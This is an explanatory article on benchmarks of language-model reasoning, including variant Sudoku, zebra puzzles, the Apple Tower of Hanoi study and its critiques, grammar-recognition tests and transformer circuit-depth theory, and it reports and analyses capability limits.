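Ordinary Sudoku is so common that a model may have seen many solved examples in training. *Sudoku-Bench*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, changes the rules to make those examples less useful. Seely and colleagues included 100 puzzles: 15 at 4 by 4, 15 at 6 by 6 and 70 at 9 by 9. Twenty of the 9 by 9 puzzles are difficult ordinary Sudokus from the publisher Nikoli, and the hosts of the YouTube channel *Cracking the Cryptic* picked the other fifty. Many of the puzzles start with few digits or none, so a solver first has to work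 out how the rules interact, an insight enthusiasts call the break-in.

In a puzzle called *Ascension*, for instance, the grid starts empty. The digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base, and equal digits may not be a chess knight's move apart. Together with the ordinary rules, this forces the digits in five circles to increase from the lower left of the grid to the upper right. The digit in the second circle must also equal the sum of three digits. Only 6 is large enough for that and still leaves three larger digits for the remaining circles, which must therefore be 7, 8 and 9. An expert worked this out in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in 35. The puzzle is rated easy, at two stars out of five, but no model that Seely and colleagues tested made any progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules and then resorted to guessing.

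The models could not run code. A program can easily solve *Ascension* and many of the other variants, but it does so by a search that bypasses the insight Seely and colleagues wanted to test.

At launch in May 2025, the best score was 14%, by OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at high reasoning effort. It solved 11 of the 4 by 4 puzzles, one 6 by 6 and two 9 by 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 11% and solved no 9 by 9 puzzles. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle, and each of the smaller sizes had only 15 puzzles, so one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points to the score for that size.

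For these scores, the models had to give the whole solution in one reply. In a second test, a model placed at least one digit per turn, saw the updated grid, and continued until it finished or made a mistake. It could backtrack in its reasoning but could not change a digit it had placed. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 of the 4 by 4 puzzles. On the 9 by 9 puzzles, it placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before its first mistake and solved none.

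Placing the first digit takes a single inference in an easy ordinary Sudoku, but in *Ascension* it takes the central insight of the whole puzzle. Sakana AI (2025) reported in March that some models did reasonably well at finishing partly completed grids. Without that help, even the most advanced models failed to place a single correct digit on average.

Seely and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the break-in, because the turn-by-turn format made little difference on the larger puzzles. That explanation is plausible for puzzles on which a model never got started. But Sakana AI also describes models that filled almost the whole grid with digits that fitted locally before reaching a contradiction. That failure looks more like trouble sustaining a long deduction than a lack of insight.

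Later models improved on these scores. The newsletter Generative AI Art reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 33% of the benchmark, about double the previous best. It also called GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9 by 9 Sudoku, but according to the benchmark's launch results, o3-mini had already solved two. In March 2026 another newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, listed GPT-5 at high effort as the leader on the 9 by 9 puzzles in the turn-by-turn test, with 18 of 70 solved (25.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved none in that test.

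Sakana AI also released a set of 100 handmade Sudokus from Nikoli with ordinary rules, including the 20 in the benchmark. The latest language models of the time did poorly on these too, according to *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), a 2026 Japanese conference paper by Karasawa and Ichikawa.

### Who lives in which house

Puzzles with written clues spare a model the trouble of reading a grid's columns from text. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, made 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house. One of their examples has three houses in a row. Their occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold, who each have a different favourite drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

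1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric is the one who likes milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold is the one who drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so he can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric, who drinks milk, is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold, who drinks water, can't be in house 1, so he is in house 2, and Peter is in house 1 and drinks tea. Eric must then be the photographer, and Peter is the gardener.

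To make a puzzle, Lin and colleagues filled in a solution at random, listed clues that were true of it, and removed clues as long as a solver confirmed that only one solution remained. They made 40 puzzles for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as name or drink.

They measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible arrangements before the solver reads any clues. With *N* houses there are *N*! ways (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1) to distribute the values of one attribute, so with *M* attributes the number of arrangements is

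(*N*!)<sup>*M*</sup>

This gives 216 arrangements for the example above and about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> for six houses with six attributes. The second measure is the number of conflicts that Z3, a standard logic solver, encounters while solving the puzzle. A conflict is a contradiction that forces the solver to backtrack. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, as in the example. Because the number varies, Lin and colleagues averaged it over 32 runs.

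The table shows the share of puzzles that each model solved completely, by number of arrangements. Lin and colleagues counted the best of three runs for o1 and a single run for the others.

| Model | Under 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
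| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy also fell steeply as conflicts increased, and most models struggled on puzzles where the Z3 solver recorded more than 20. Both measures tend to rise with puzzle size, so these results don't separate the effect of many possibilities from the effect of a lot of backtracking.

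A puzzle's difficulty depends on more than the number of possible arrangements. The largest logic puzzles in *LR2Bench* have about 1.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> arrangements, which would put them in the third column of the table. o1-preview solved 59.5% of the puzzles in that column but only 10% of the ones in *LR2Bench*. The *LR2Bench* puzzles, which Chen and colleagues took from a puzzle website, have more complicated clues. One clue is that, of Malia and the person with the 10-speed bike, one has an anniversary on January 28 and the other on November 23. A solver has to combine a clue like this with others to work out which date belongs to whom.

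### Bigger models, more attempts and self-checking

Larger models did better on easy puzzles but hardly any better on hard ones. Llama-3.1-405B, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B version, solved twice as many of the smallest puzzles, but it solved almost none of those with more than a million possible arrangements. Lin and colleagues call this steep fall in accuracy the "curse of complexity".

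They also tried to improve GPT-4o's results without retraining it. They generated up to 128 answers per puzzle and chose one by vote or with a reward model. The vote favoured the grid whose cells agreed best with the other grids, while the reward model was a second network that scored the answers. In another test, they warned GPT-4o that its answer might be wrong and asked it to look for mistakes.

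| Method | All puzzles | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 31.7% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Vote among 32 answers | 38.0% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Reward model picks from 32 | 33.9% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Model checks its own answer | 33.0% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Model learns whether it was right, then revises | 34.8% | 24.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
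| At least one of 128 answers is right | 69.1% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |

The last row counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 128 answers is right. GPT-4o could not use this method alone, because someone has to know which answer is right. GPT-4o could often produce the solution, but neither voting nor the reward model reliably picked it out. For puzzles with between a thousand and a million possible arrangements, the 128 answers included a right one for 93% of the puzzles, but a vote among them found it for only 32%. A short program that tests each grid against the clues could close this gap. The 93% figure is unlikely to be luck, since 128 random guesses would rarely include the right arrangement out of thousands. Luck matters more for the smallest puzzles, some of which have only four possible arrangements.

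Self-checking raised the overall score only from 31.7% to 33.0%, and a second round lowered it to 32.1%. Even when Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o that its answer was definitely wrong, it rarely found the right one in one more attempt, so failing to notice mistakes was only part of the problem.

One long chain of thought worked better than many short ones on the hardest puzzles. GPT-4o averaged about 540 tokens of working per answer, or about 70,000 for 128 answers. The hidden chain of thought of o1-preview averaged about 5,300 tokens. Yet o1-preview solved 17% of the puzzles with at least 10<sup>10</sup> possible arrangements, while at least one of GPT-4o's 128 attempts was correct for only 7%. Separate attempts don't deepen the reasoning because none can build on another's results.

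o1's lead over GPT-4o was also much larger on puzzles with a million or more arrangements than on the smallest ones, as one would expect if the lack of a System 2 caused the failures. But these are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step-by-step working.

Writing out more reasoning did not remove the decline, however. Up to about 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Beyond 30 conflicts its output stopped growing. Lin and colleagues suggest that it had reached its maximum reasoning capacity, but it may equally have learned in training to stop at about that length. They also interpret the curse of complexity as a sign of "inherent constraints" in the models' reasoning. But in their table, o1 solved 42.5% of the largest puzzles, while no ordinary model solved more than 1%. This supports the weaker conclusion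 that something limited the ordinary models on these puzzles, but it was not a limit on language models in general.

The solutions that o1 showed to users were often as incomplete as the Sudoku explanations in the Colorado study. In one case its answer was correct, but it ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a character called Bob and put him in house 3 without mentioning house 2.

### Famous puzzles in disguise

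A correct answer may also come from memory. The original "Zebra" puzzle and a close relative, the "Einstein" puzzle, appear with their solutions on many websites, so they are probably in models' training data. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, built the Mystery-Zebra benchmark to find out how much this matters. They made 19 altered versions of each puzzle without changing its logic, so the same deductions solve every version. Some versions only rephrase the clues in a uniform way. Others replace one to five whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies, or keep the categories and replace the items in them, such as yellow with azure.

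Beyer and Reed scored models by the share of cells they got right. Both puzzles have five items in each category, so placing the items at random would score 20% on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell as it was more heavily disguised, and came close to 20% when all five categories were replaced. They did about as badly when the categories stayed the same and only the items changed. DeepSeek-R1 did better. It still scored well with two categories replaced and clearly above chance when only the items changed, but its scores also fell under heavier disguise.

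Most models did better on a rephrased version of the Zebra puzzle than on the wording found online, and GPT-4o-mini got 97% of the cells right after rephrasing. The models probably relied on the familiar items and their places in the solution rather than on memory of the exact text. When Beyer and Reed replaced more than two categories, only DeepSeek-R1 scored significantly above chance.

Mystery-Zebra also contains 4,250 new puzzles, which no model can have memorised. Beyer and Reed sorted these puzzles into 12 levels by how little information the clues convey, and gave them only to open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of these models, got 57% of the cells right at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Some of that decline may be due to larger grids, because certain difficult clues don't fit into small ones. The number of items had a clear effect of its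 own. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75% on puzzles with two items in a single category, where chance is 50%. Its score fell to 20%, exactly chance, on puzzles with five items in each of five categories.

Beyer and Reed conclude that model size made only a minor difference up to 70 billion parameters, but their results vary by model family. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 scored 30% at the easiest level and 20% at the hardest, while the 70B version scored 51% and 28%. Qwen2.5 got worse with size, falling from 38% to 29% at the easiest level. These averages leave out answers in the wrong format, so the two sizes may not have been scored on exactly the same puzzles.

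Beyer and Reed also tested the models on the famous puzzles and their disguised versions by asking for the position of one item at a time instead of the whole grid. The models could make only a few inferences in a row.

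## Is the collapse on longer puzzles real, or produced by the tests?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models almost never solve a puzzle once it passes a certain size. Critics replied that the tests had required answers too long to write, had included puzzles with no solution and had not let the models run code. The first two objections are right about the largest puzzles, but the models had already failed on much smaller ones, so their collapse was real. In the best-known case, the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed to write out a long list of moves without a mistake, which is different from failing to deduce something difficult.

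### Four puzzles that grow one piece at a time

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) picked four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the basic rules. They simulated each puzzle with a program so they could check every move and find the first illegal one.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
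| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping forward | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
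| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into one, taking only the top block each time | Grows roughly in step with *n* | About 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Suppose there are two actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds two people. Actor 2 crosses with agent 2, who brings the boat back. Both agents then cross, which leaves actor 1 alone and reunites actor 2 with agent 2. Agent 1 returns and fetches actor 1. This takes five crossings, and the solver has to check both banks and the boat each time.

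Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same network. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools.

### Where a long chain of thought helped

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached somewhat larger sizes before it did. The same pattern held when Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which an ordinary model could use for more attempts.

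Comparing these pairs is fairer than comparing o1 with GPT-4o on the house puzzles, because the two models in each pair share a network. The results support the idea that a lack of working causes some failures, but only in the middle range. Where both kinds of model scored zero, more working of the sort these models produced did not help.

A score of zero in 25 attempts does not quite rule out occasional success, since a model that solved 11% of such puzzles would still fail all 25 about one time in twenty. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) objects more generally that the scores are reported without margins of error. This omission matters most when comparing models on medium-sized puzzles, and hardly affects the evidence for the overall fall in scores, which appeared in every model and on every puzzle.

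Claude's chain of thought also changed as the puzzles grew. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early, then tried wrong alternatives. On medium ones, it found the right solution only after wrong attempts. On the largest, the chain of thought contained no correct solution, and Claude often stuck with an early wrong one. On the Tower of Hanoi, this last pattern began at eight disks.

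### Why the Tower of Hanoi is long but not hard

To move a tower of *n* disks, a solver moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Every extra disk roughly doubles the list. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

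The individual moves never get harder, though. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed direction around the three pegs. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A solver who knows this never has to guess or backtrack. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, makes the same point by counting one option per move.

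Each move can be worked out from its step number alone, without knowing the earlier moves. The number of times the step number can be halved before it becomes odd, plus one, gives the disk that moves, counting from the smallest. Step 100 halves twice, to 50 and then 25, so it moves the third-smallest disk. A similar formula gives the pegs. Ten people could therefore each write a tenth of the list without consulting one another. The ten-disk solution is 1,023 moves long but has very little depth. A model that works out each move from the previous position adds depth that the puzzle doesn't require, and its earlier mistakes can then affect later moves.

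The number of moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution measures how long a model can keep carrying out a simple procedure, but it is almost no guide to how difficult a deduction the model can make. A hard Sudoku, by contrast, has only 81 digits in its answer, but finding a single one may take a long what-if argument.

The Apple results fit this distinction. The reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took around 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that took far fewer. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Lawsen attributes these differences to how hard each decision is. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few in training. They point out that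 an 11-move crossing leaves far less to search than a 255-move tower. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Under either one, the number of moves doesn't show which kind of puzzle is harder, and Shojaee and colleagues say they use it mainly to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

### Was there room to write the answer?

The objection about output limits concerns the Tower of Hanoi, where the answer gets much longer with each added disk. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. At Khan and colleagues' lower estimate of eight tokens, 13 disks still slightly exceed the limit, so no model could have passed at that size, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point and dropped everything above 12 disks from a revised version of *The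 Illusion of Thinking*.

Even 12 disks may be too many. The prompt required the models to list every move whenever they explored a possible solution in their working. Two full lists for 12 disks, one in the working and one in the answer, would exceed the limit on either estimate.

But the token limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. A nine-disk answer takes about 5,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues add 10,000 to 20,000 for the chain of thought, but the total is still less than half of the allowance. So they are wrong to say that the 13-disk limit matches the reported point of failure. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is an answer from someone else's replication, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

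Such abbreviation would explain an answer that breaks off, but not an illegal move. The first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves needed for eight disks, and after about 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. With 12 disks, Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten. Lack of space doesn't explain why Claude would fail sooner on a longer puzzle.

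Randomness doesn't explain the collapse either. Software normally picks each token partly by chance, so a long list of moves gives many chances for an unlucky pick. But when Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness turned off, it did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18.2%. The remaining explanation is that the model sometimes ranked a wrong move above the right one. Each added disk doubles the list, so even a small, steady rate of such errors would make the solve rate drop abruptly.

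The Blocks World prompt is a smaller concern. Lawsen quotes it as asking for the minimum sequence of moves, which can be much harder to find than any sequence that works. The scoring accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score. The prompt in the revised version leaves out the word "minimum".

### Crossings that have no solution

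Lawsen's most damaging finding was that some of the River Crossing puzzles are impossible to solve. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted every failure at those sizes against the models. They have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs.

Apple's main finding on this puzzle doesn't depend on the impossible cases, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs. That case has a short solution of 11 crossings. There are only 128 ways to distribute six people and a boat between two banks, many of them forbidden, so a short program can quickly check them all. Claude typically made its first illegal move around the fourth crossing. Of all the Apple results, this one is the hardest to attribute to the length of the answer.

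Lawsen also writes that the models received zero for correctly recognising that the large puzzles had no solution. But Khan and colleagues, three researchers at Pfizer, found that without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed every case beyond the trivial ones, including five pairs with a boat for three. In some cases it confidently answered that a solvable puzzle was logically impossible. If a model gives the same answer for solvable and unsolvable puzzles, that answer doesn't show that it recognised which ones had no solution.

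### Handing over the method, and allowing tools

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, written in the prompt as pseudocode (a program outline in near-English). They expected following an algorithm to take much less work than finding one, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it.

For the Tower of Hanoi, critics suggested that the models already knew the famous algorithm, so giving it to them again made no difference. Lawsen has some evidence for this. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5) were nearly always right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have memorised. Still, a model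 that can write the program but not the list of moves has the method and can't carry it out reliably, which agrees with the Apple finding more than it refutes it.

In reply to the critics, Shojaee and colleagues cite Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, as proof that the problem is general. But the pseudocode for that puzzle in the appendix to *The Illusion of Thinking* describes a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, without listing the right moves or giving a rule that produces them. A model that followed it would still have to write out the whole search, which might be much longer than the 24-move solution. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi test, the Checker Jumping test therefore doesn't isolate execution.

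Khan and colleagues interpret the algorithm result differently. They argue that if the models have the right procedure but fail to carry it out, the cause is having to write out thousands of steps in text. They call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an "agentic gap". When they let o4-mini write and run Python code, it solved River Crossing for two to five pairs, including the five-pair case it had failed in text. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, also solved these cases with code. Both usually wrote a program that searched through the possible positions.

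They then tried a version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, which has about two trillion arrangements, too many for such a search. GPT-4o made a flawed plan, ran it and gave an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but its simulation exposed the error, and it switched to a plan that worked by moving the members of each pair together.

Khan and colleagues present this as success far beyond the size at which models had collapsed, but 20 pairs with a four-seat boat is an easier puzzle than it sounds. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 37 trips. Every actor is always with their own agent, so there is no risk of breaking the rule. A three-seat boat doesn't allow this method, so five pairs in that boat probably require more deduction than 20 in the larger one. The evidence is also limited to a handful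 of chat sessions. They do show clearly that a model can use a program to discover its own mistake and change its approach, and that having the tool was not enough for GPT-4o.

Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand. The designers of several Sudoku tests banned code for the same reason. A ban makes sense in a test of whether a network can sustain a chain of deductions in its own text, but it makes the result a poor guide to what a model can do in ordinary use, where it can often run code.

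### Less working on harder problems

Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens in each chain of thought. The count rose with puzzle size until near the collapse, then fell, even though most of the token allowance was still unused. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. On the house puzzles, o1-preview's output had only stopped growing. Khan and colleagues liken the drop to a person sensibly giving up on a hopeless task, but the token counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

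Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, found the same rise and fall in a test that needs only a one-word answer. Each problem consists of a grammar, meaning a set of rules for replacing symbols, and a string. The model must say whether the rules can produce the string. A small grammar might have these rules:

```
S -> X Y
X -> P Q        Y -> Q P
P -> red        Q -> blue
```

Starting from S, the rules give X Y, then P Q Q P, and finally "red blue blue red", but they can't produce "blue red blue red". The real grammars have two types of rules, with up to 500 of each, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. In a large grammar, many rules may lead to the same symbol, so the solver has to try different combinations.

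In April and May 2025, Petty and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and three small open ones. The best model, o3, scored 70.4% and o4-mini scored 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models did worse as the problems grew, and on the largest grammars they scored close to 50% or below it.

The models wrote the most reasoning on short strings, about a tenth of what they could have written, and then wrote less as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the responses of the three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible. Most of the systematic attempts to derive the string were on short strings. On longer ones, the models switched to guessing from clues such as the string's length, at about the same point as they began to write less. GPT-5's labels agreed with the majority of human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 responses, which is enough to show a large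 shift but not its exact size. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so the claim that they also began to guess is based on their similar token counts.

The one-word answer removes the problem of output length, but the working can still be very long. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is 62.5 million steps, far too many to write out. No model could have solved the largest problems by following that algorithm on paper, and Petty and colleagues predict failure beyond some size. The models stopped with nine-tenths of their token allowance unused, but if the work grows with the cube of the length, ten times as many tokens would cover strings only about twice as long. Continuing would therefore have only postponed the collapse.

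Two design details may have made the results look worse. The small open models could write only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so their failures are weak evidence about long reasoning. The prompt also allowed any strategy and did not ask for a complete derivation, and Petty and colleagues suggest that more explicit guidance might improve performance. Neither they nor the Apple team made a model keep working systematically past the point where it normally stopped, so it is unclear how many of the failures the drop in effort caused.

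### A later test that included Sudoku

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) repeated Apple's approach with nine puzzles and six models, some of them newer than those Apple tested. The models did worst on Sudoku, where only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the first level and no model solved any level above it.

That result probably reflects the test as much as the models. Utsho and colleagues describe the first level of each puzzle as a check that a model understands the rules and the format, requiring only short chains of reasoning. Four of the six models failed this check on Sudoku, including Gemini 3 Pro, which passed more than 70% of the whole collection. The prompt gave each Sudoku as a single string of 81 characters and required the answer in the same form. To find a column, a model has to count characters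 in the string, and one missing digit in its answer shifts all the later ones.

GPT-5 Pro's other results also point to the format. It passed every level up to the sixth on Boolean satisfiability, in which a solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Like Sudoku, this is a constraint satisfaction problem, but its answer is a labelled list of variables rather than an unbroken string. The comparison is only suggestive, because the levels of different puzzles may not be equally hard. GPT-5 Pro also failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, which again suggests that carrying out a long procedure and making hard deductions are separate abilities.

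Output limits are a problem here too. Utsho and colleagues set the token limit high enough for the easier levels but didn't raise it for the harder ones. They called any answer a "collapse" if it was incomplete or their program couldn't read it, so the category could include models that ran out of tokens, misplaced a bracket or lost track of the puzzle. They also used one prompt per puzzle, and acknowledge that other prompts might change the level at which models fail.

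### How much of the original claim survives

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their data support the narrower conclusion that early 2025 reasoning models, working without tools, could not reliably follow a simple procedure for a few hundred steps and failed some puzzles with solutions of only 11 or 24 moves. The models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard for them, which *RELIC* confirms on an unrelated task. These findings hold even without the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the oversized Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

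The claim that the barrier is "fundamental" does not hold up. A fixed barrier in the networks should not move when developers train new models of the same general kind, but leading models' scores on very hard Sudokus rose from zero to roughly half within 2026. The Apple tests also could not measure how much hard deduction the models were capable of, because only the length grows in the Tower of Hanoi, and length and difficulty grow together in the other three puzzles. Sudoku separates length from difficulty better, because every 9 by 9 puzzle has an 81-digit answer regardless of how hard it is. A model that solves the easy ones and fails the hard ones therefore cannot have failed because the answer was too long.

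## What can a model work out without writing down its steps?

A language model that has to answer immediately can still carry out several dependent steps inside its network. Theorists have proved that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain problems once they grow large enough, and that a chain of thought removes this limit. The proofs don't rule out solving a puzzle as small as a 9 by 9 Sudoku, so only testing can show what real models can do. Around the end of 2025, the best models could sometimes combine two or three remembered facts without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can combine four or five, but it still gets most Sudoku questions wrong.

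### How layers limit dependent steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for every token in the text so far. Each layer updates all of these lists at once. Each token's list first takes in information from earlier tokens through attention, and then a small network transforms the result. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for any earlier token, but nothing that layer 10 computes can reach a lower layer until the model writes a token. Each step that builds on a previous result therefore has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can do before it writes a token.

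In the earlier 4 by 4 Sudoku, the 4 at r4c1 leads to the 3 at r2c1, which leads to the 2 at r2c4. If a network needed two layers for each deduction, this chain would take six layers. The other eight deductions could happen in parallel in those same layers, because no chain in the puzzle is longer than three deductions. Once the model writes a digit, that digit becomes input to the next forward pass, where the model can use all its layers again. This helps a little even when the model writes only the answer, since it can use the digits it has already written to work out later ones.

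Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to count the steps. It measures the longest chain of elementary operations, each combining two numbers, that a model can complete without passing through a written token. For a standard transformer this is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each token's list, *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add up many numbers in pairs, so a million of them take only 20 rounds. A network with 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to this, while doubling the layers doubles it. Most of these operations are the internal arithmetic of a layer, so the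 total is far larger than the number of deductions the network can make.

### Shallow circuits and the class TC<sup>0</sup>

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to prove that a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems. A circuit consists of connected simple gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, and the gates include majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. A large enough team could solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Examples include counting votes and multiplying two long numbers.

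A model probably can't follow an arbitrarily long shuffle without writing down its steps. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each line of a list describes how to rearrange the cups. One person following *n* rearrangements in order needs *n* steps. A team can work in parallel, combining each pair of neighbouring lines into a single rearrangement. This halves the list in every round, so 1,024 lines take ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and theorists believe that no fixed number would be enough for all lists.

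William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one forward pass, can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. They assume that the number of bits in each of the network's internal values grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. This assumption is mild because it allows enough bits for a position to store its own place in the text. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that the limit is tighter if the number of bits stays fixed. Such a network can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

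Guhao Feng and colleagues applied this kind of limit to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). They proved that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly give the value of every nested arithmetic expression, or the solution of every system of linear equations, unless the network grows faster than any power of the problem's length. Their proof assumes that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, a class that contains the cup problem and allows a circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists accept this assumption.

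### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, the model can solve the cup problem by writing the ball's position after each rearrangement. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next line of the list, so a few layers are enough for a list of any length.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this idea. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes *T* tokens of working can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, because each token can record the output of one gate. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the gain depends on the length of the working.

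| Working allowed for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Grows like log *n* | Slightly more at most |
| Grows in proportion to *n* | Also everything solvable in one reading with a fixed amount of memory, such as the cup problem |
| Grows as a power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of *n* |

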